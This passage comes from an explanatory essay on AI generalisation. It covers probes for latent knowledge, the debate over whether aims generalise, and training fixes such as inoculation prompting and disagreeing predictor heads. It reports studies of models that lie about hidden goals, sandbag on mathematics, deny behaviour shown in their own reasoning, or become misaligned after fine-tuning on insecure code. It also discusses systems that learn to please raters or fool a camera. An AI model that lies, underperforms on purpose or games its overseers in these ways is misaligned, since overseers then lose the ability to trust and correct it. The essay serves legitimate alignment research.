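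These results were good, but they depended on the layer probed. In Bob's contexts, probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer.

#### The same ambiguity inside the probe

A probe is also a learned predictor, and Alice's questions don't determine what it learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if the model answers every training question correctly, "this is correct" and "the model will say this" have identical labels. Ignoring the part of the model's activity that covers its answer doesn't help, because the labels are still identical. Mallen and colleagues separated the two by training probes on correct labels in Bob's contexts, which recovered 98% of the gap. But this requires knowing the correct answers where the model gives wrong ones.

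Even a probe trained this way learns from human labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these labels reflect what people know, which may differ from what the model represents as true. If the model's representation is more accurate than the labels, a probe that fits the labels perfectly has learned to predict what people would answer, as the human simulator does.

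#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support the view that models often represent correct answers they don't give. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the first digit of the correct sum even when the model's answer was wrong. The probes were accurate only in deeper layers, although earlier layers already contained the numbers to be added, which suggests that the probes weren't doing the addition themselves. The paper still cautions that the evidence doesn't establish a clean internal representation of the correct answer.

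A probe might only measure how confident the model is. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The models got 39% of the items wrong in the half where they were most confident. On those items, the probes' AUROC exceeded that of the models' stated confidence by a median of 0.18 for one type of probe and 0.30 for the other. The probes therefore added information in the cases where a model is most likely to repeat a human mistake.

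Probes are less impressive when compared with asking the model directly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) examined eight models trained to pursue hidden goals and lie about them. Its methods included using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and asking the model itself whether it had responded truthfully.

| Method | Median AUROC | Lies caught when 2% of honest answers are wrongly flagged |
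|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.94 | 43% |
| Probe | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model's own report | 0.91 | 39% |

All three look accurate by AUROC but miss more than half the lies at this low false-alarm rate. Four types of probe also scored only 0.60 to 0.64 on a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics, a failure the medians don't show.

Such results may not hold for a model under pressure to hide what it knows. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 models that mention a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it when asked. Their reasoning confirms that they have the information they deny. The study did not train any of them to evade lie detectors, and it calls doing so an important next step.

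#### When another concept is easier to find

Some methods avoid human labels and look for a consistent distinction in the model's own responses, but they may find the wrong one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a test in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's concept of a good poem.

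*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a more worrying failure. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods tested produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched explicitness. Every method lost accuracy when a feature unrelated to the truth was very prominent in the model. "What the user wants to hear" may be such a feature. These methods thus rank distinctions by how prominent they are in the model, and they find the truth only if it is the most prominent.

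Other methods train the model to do the translating. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good the oversight is, then, after training, asks it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. No training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method still depends on how the model extrapolates the scale of oversight quality.

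In all the experiments with known results, the researchers had to know the right answers to score the methods, so they tested facts that people can state. These experiments show that a model can retain knowledge even when it gives wrong answers, but they don't test whether the methods can translate from concepts that people lack.

### Do aims generalise as well as abilities?

A similar dispute concerns what AI systems will try to do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce systems with strange, inhuman drives, which would lead them to behave in ways that are rewarded in training but catastrophic elsewhere.

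The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he replied to the book, is less pessimistic. He argues that pretraining on human text gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to act on them. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have aimed human desires directly at spreading genes, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith adds that simple training methods have produced good behaviour that extends fairly well to new situations. He thinks people who count strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard should also count these successes as evidence that it is easier.

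He accepts that a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, and that researchers may find human-like features more easily than others.

The pessimistic reply is that a preference for simplicity does more to make models capable than to give them the right aims. An accurate picture of the world is useful for almost any training task, so many different kinds of training push towards it. A model that has learned the wrong boiling point for a chemical will also make failed predictions and can trace the mistake. A model that has learned to please its raters instead of helping them does not make failed predictions as a result. If it notices the difference between pleasing and helping, it will use the aims it already has to judge whether to change. The simplest policy that fits the ratings may also include the raters' biases, because a policy that ignores those biases scores slightly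 worse.

The two sides are partly discussing different steps. Carlsmith's argument gives good reason to think that human concepts are available to the model, so an honest policy takes fewer bits to specify. But the model also learns from the same text what people approve of and what they can be made to believe, so the rival policy takes fewer bits too. Fine-tuning experiments don't settle which policy training will favour, since both good and bad behaviour can generalise from narrow training.

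Carlsmith's stronger reply is that a model's aims don't have to match ours exactly. Image classifiers are useful despite adversarial examples, and an AI system could be safe if it follows instructions and refuses to seize power in the situations it actually encounters. He still says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems smarter than people to behave well despite strange drives. The reply works best for tasks whose results people can check. In the vault, "keep the diamond safe" and "keep the camera showing a diamond" earn the same approval, so a system that had learned the second instruction would appear to be following the first.

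## Changing which generalisation a model prefers

In the vault example, nobody can label the case that separates "keep the diamond safe" from "keep the camera showing a diamond". Most developers can label at least some of the cases that separate the generalisation they want from the one they don't, and adding those cases to the training data is the first thing to try.

### Add data that separate the rivals

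An ideal learner needs very few examples on which a shortcut and the intended rule disagree before it prefers the intended rule. Suppose the shortcut is 20 bits shorter and 1% of labels are wrong. Each correctly labelled example of this kind favours the intended rule by 99 to 1, or about 6.6 bits. Three such examples almost cancel the shortcut's 20-bit advantage, and after a fourth the learner prefers the intended rule.

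Networks trained by gradient descent usually need many more separating examples, because rare cases hardly affect the average error. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested agents in three kinds of maze. When training mazes were drawn at random, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until mazes that separated it from the intended goal made up about 1% of the total in one kind and about 10% in the other two.

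A developer has to know the rival rule to construct such cases by hand. The same paper tests a way to find them without that knowledge, in which a program collects the mazes where the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent on them. Regret is the highest reward possible in a maze minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has almost no regret on average, but a large regret in the rare maze where the cheese is elsewhere. The program will therefore keep training the agent on those rare mazes.

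In one task, every regret-based method avoided the wrong goal when 1% of the mazes separated the two goals, while random drawing needed about 10%. The strongest method did well in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the goals, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward. When it had to estimate that reward from past results, it did worse than random drawing in the most complex task. All these methods also need separating mazes to turn up and the reward in them to be correct, so they would not help with emeralds before the date.

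Extra data can also rule out one generalisation but leave a narrower one. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. One fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes contradicted "give harmful answers" but not "give harmful answers about the sea". Harmless fish recipes would have contradicted the second rule too.

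They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with harmless chat. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% when told to answer as a Python string. In another experiment, they trained the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers with the Python instruction to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

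### Penalise complexity

When nobody knows the rival rule, a developer can add a complexity penalty to the training objective and hope that the intended rule is the simpler one. The usual penalties are L1, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2, the sum of their squares.

Neither measures description length. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes more digits to write. In principle, a network could store its whole training set in the digits of one small weight.

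Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared these penalties with an objective that counts bits directly:

total = bits to describe the network + bits to describe the data, given the network's predictions.

The second term is the ordinary training loss. The first covers the network's units, connections and activation functions, with its weights written as fractions.

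The task was to predict the next symbol in strings from six small artificial languages. For each language, Abudy and colleagues already had a network whose predictions matched the true probabilities almost perfectly. They started the search from that network and checked whether the search kept it under each objective. The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum when the search could change only the weights.

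| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| The same with c's added | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Nested brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Nested brackets, two kinds | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Nested sums | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| A fragment of English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

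In the harder languages, L1 and L2 both drove the search away from the exact solution, and L2 was sometimes no better than no penalty. Many of these networks assigned zero probability to symbols that then occurred. That would make the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced the zeros with a tiny positive probability.

They also used gradient descent on the three simplest languages. Both weight penalties gave worse results than no penalty, with L1 as much as 5.0% above the optimum and L2 as much as 4.4%. But they tried only one penalty strength, and a weaker one might have done less damage.

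The description-length objective didn't always keep the exact solution either. When the search could also change the architecture, it shortened the network for two kinds of brackets from 579 bits to 327, and the test loss rose to 2.0% above the optimum. This saved 252 bits on the network and added only about 9 bits to the encoding of the 500 training strings. At that rate, the exact network would give the shorter total description only with more than about 14,000 training strings.

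The choice of vocabulary matters here too, because the search could use whatever operations the exact network used, such as taking the remainder after division by 3 for the two kinds of brackets. The code was therefore chosen with the intended rule in mind, which made that rule short. The search had the same operations under every penalty, so the comparison between penalties is still fair.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gradient descent can't minimise a bit count, because the count changes in jumps as the weights change. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. Each run took 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient descent experiments finished in under an hour on a personal computer. Because the exact network was included from the start, the results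 show which solution ranks best under the objective, but not whether a search could find it unaided.

Abudy and colleagues did not test transformers. Weight decay is still the practical penalty for large models, but the rule it favours can depend on the network's depth, as it did in the bracket experiments by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues.

### Shape the internal features

A penalty can also apply to a network's internal activity instead of its weights. Sheppard and colleagues introduced one in November 2026 as a remedy for fractured representations. They call it a unified factored organizer, or UFO. It is an autoencoder, a small network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer, in some cases only two numbers wide, and then reconstructs the input from what got through. Regular patterns survive this better than irregular ones. The main network trains on

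task error + λ × the autoencoder's reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main network can therefore reduce its loss by making its activity easier to compress.

Sheppard and colleagues rescale the activity to a standard size so that the main network cannot reduce the penalty by making all its signals smaller. They also train the autoencoder only on the activity it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it would learn to reconstruct the irregular patterns and stop penalising them.

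Sheppard and colleagues first tried this on the network that draws the Picbreeder butterfly. Judging by eye, they found that far more hidden units showed symmetrical patterns in the successful runs than after ordinary training, and some showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. The added regularity made the networks' drawings of the small body slightly less accurate.

On division problems modulo 97, the transformer typically took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on held-out problems with weight decay alone. Adding the best organizer cut this to 8,000 steps, and all eight runs, each with a different random seed, succeeded. This organizer applied its penalty to attention weights, which set how much the processing of each token draws on the other tokens. With the same type of organizer applied to ordinary hidden units, the transformer took 48,000 steps, and one of the eight runs failed.

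The attention version took 8,000 steps when the autoencoder was trained selectively and 38,000 when it was trained on all the activity. With a frozen, random autoencoder, only one run in eight succeeded within 150,000 steps. Without weight decay, the best organizer reduced the typical time from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs hadn't succeeded after 4 million.

These figures count training steps, and each step takes more computation because there is a second network to train. The fastest version needs a fixed slot for every possible input, which works for 9,312 division problems but not for ordinary language. A version that processes one input at a time doesn't need these slots and still took only 13,000 steps, but it relies on every input having the same length and layout. Sheppard and colleagues tested only small models, so nobody yet knows whether the method improves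 the features of a large language model.

The division experiment also doesn't show that the penalty changes which rule the network ends up with, since the network reaches the same rule without it, only later. A shortcut can have very compressible features. In the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, the digit may well be easier to compress than the photograph. If so, an organizer would strengthen the shortcut. Training on those pictures with and without the penalty would be a simple way to test this.

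### Explain the data to the model

Sometimes training examples show a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes an easy remedy for language models: adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then removing that instruction afterwards.

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that instruction was removed, though often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but often still answered in Spanish.

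Their explanation is that training changes a model only to the extent that the examples are improbable under it. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the instruction and 9 in 10 with it. A Spanish answer then carries about 10 bits of surprise without the instruction but only 0.15 bits with it. The instruction therefore leaves little for the model to learn about Spanish, while the capitals are as surprising as they were without it.

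Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a smaller model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, who wrote in capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

The method also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets, including insecure code. The prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers on other subjects, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in misalignment when a developer used inoculation in production training.

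#### What the prompt leaves behind

Inoculation often makes the unwanted trait conditional instead of removing it. The training data fit both "misbehave when told to" and "misbehave whenever there is an instruction of roughly this kind". Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset of harmless personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the fine-tuned model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the training format. They then inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them rarely or never gave the name without an instruction, but gave it nearly every time with the training instruction. Some also did so after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

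The results varied widely between random seeds, and with a different inoculation prompt, the suppressed behaviour returned only when the test prompt was very similar to the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce internal activity closer to the inoculation prompt's. Li, Dai and colleagues similarly found that emergent misalignment is strongest near the training data.

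Inoculating a model with a made-up word doesn't prevent other cues from raising misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a new token with no earlier associations, but a cue about quarantine still raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others.

The leak was smaller when GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the exact prompt, 11.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with similar wording but a harmless meaning had no effect. The researchers did not see the same benefit with Qwen3-32B.

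#### Adapters in place of prompts

An inoculation prompt works poorly if the model can't or won't follow it. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a set of extra weights, called an adapter. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone and freeze it. They then attach it to the model while training a second adapter on the real data, and discard the frozen one afterwards. Because the frozen adapter already accounts for the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it.

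In one test, the training answers were in French and written in a cipher. With adapters, the model learned some French but did not reliably learn the cipher, whereas prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. Adapters gave the best trade-offs on average over nine experiments, but the margins of error were too wide to show how much they improve on other methods. The basic adapter left far fewer unexpected triggers than prompting. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait also kept more of the unwanted one and left more triggers.

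Users of either method should test the model with prompts that resemble the training data and the inoculation prompt, including prompts with the opposite meaning. Most of Dubiński and colleagues' models would have passed a test that used only the standard questions.

### Keep several generalisations alive

All these methods end with a single rule. When the data can't decide between two, a developer can keep both until something else does.

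The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the general problem concept extrapolation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of a system that gets rewards for pictures of smiling people labelled "happy". As long as the smile and the word always occur together, the system has no reason to distinguish them. If it learns to change the text, it can produce a sad face labelled "happy", and its old concept splits in two. Armstrong wants the system to notice the split and list the possible meanings of its reward instead of silently continuing with one.

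A concept can also have more than one good successor. Armstrong mentions temperature, which led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm things feel. In such cases, further measurement would not show which one the old word "really" meant, so somebody has to choose.

#### Training predictors to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a training method called DivDis. Suppose every training picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The network has two output heads, and both learn to label these pictures correctly. The network also sees unlabelled pictures from where it will be used, some of which show cows on sand. Training pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on these, so that ideally one head classifies by animal and the other by background. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree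 most, and the developer keeps the head that gets them right.

When the shortcut fitted the training data perfectly, DivDis with four labels from the new setting outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Each DivDis training step takes about twice as much compute as usual.

The weakness of DivDis is that it trains its heads to make independent predictions. Suppose half the unlabelled pictures show cows and half have grass. If animal and background are mismatched in half of the pictures, the two correct classifiers share no information, and DivDis favours them. If only 10% are mismatched, the correct classifiers share 0.53 bits, and training pushes the heads away from them. A related method, D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree*, rewards classifiers for disagreeing as much as possible, which is right only if animal and background are mismatched in every unlabelled picture. *Unraveling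 the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) confirms that such methods are highly sensitive to the mixture of unlabelled data.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ACE, that needs only a minimum figure for how often the concepts disagree. Given 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a minimum of 10%, ACE picks the 50 pictures most likely to get "yes" from the first head and "no" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It then trains the heads to be more confident about those disagreements and leaves out the other 900 pictures.

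Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets. ACE with a 10% minimum did best when the concepts disagreed on 10% of pictures, and ACE with a 50% minimum did best when they disagreed on half or more. The 50% version did badly when the concepts disagreed on fewer than half, because it forced the heads to disagree about pictures on which the concepts agreed.

These methods still need a vocabulary of features. Armstrong points out that even two handwritten zeros, one above the other, contain hundreds of features, since each curve of each digit is enough to identify the class. The unlabelled data determine which of these features stop occurring together. ACE also favours boundaries that pass through regions with little data, on the assumption that human concepts have boundaries there. If the unlabelled pictures contain no cases that separate the features, as with emeralds from before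 the date, disagreement between the heads is uninformative.

#### Asking or acting

Suppose a workshop uses a two-headed network to choose stones for cutting. For a new stone, the head that judges by colour says "emerald", and the head that has learned the background of one laboratory's photographs says "not an emerald". Cutting an emerald earns £100, and cutting any other stone ruins it and loses £900. An expert who is always right charges £20, and setting the stone aside costs nothing. If p is the probability that the colour head is right, the expected results are:

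- cut now: 100p − 900(1 − p)
- ask, then cut only if it is an emerald: 100p − 20
- set aside: 0

| p | Cut now | Ask | Set aside | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −£800 | −£10 | £0 | Set aside |
| 50% | −£400 | £30 | £0 | Ask |
| 90% | £0 | £70 | £0 | Ask |
| 99% | £90 | £79 | £0 | Cut now |

Asking is best when p is between 20% and about 97.8%. The workshop still has to rank the two rules to get p, but a rough ranking is enough. If the answer also shows which head to trust for 50 similar stones, asking once is best for any p between 0.4% and 99.96%.

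The calculation assumes that the expert can tell which head is right. In the vault example, a person who watches the video would choose the wrong head, so asking them would only make the mistake look more certain.

Without a reliable expert, the workshop can act only when the heads agree. This avoids serious mistakes but wastes good stones, and it works only with a few rival generalisations. A head for grue, for example, will reject every green stone after the date. Somebody must therefore decide which rivals are plausible enough to include.

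The table matches each intervention to the failure it addresses.

| Failure | Intervention | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A known shortcut fits the training data | Add separating examples | Someone who can label them |
| An unknown shortcut fails only in rare training cases | Train on the cases with the highest regret | A correct reward and a good estimate of the best result |
| The network fits accidental details | Penalise description length | A code in which the intended rule is short, and a small network |
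| The internal features are irregular | Add a unified factored organizer | Success beyond small models, which nobody has shown |
| The data show an unwanted trait beside a wanted one | Use an inoculation prompt or adapter | Tests with prompts that might bring the trait back |
| The labelled data can't decide between rules | Train predictors that disagree, then ask or act cautiously | Unlabelled separating cases and a reliable person to ask |
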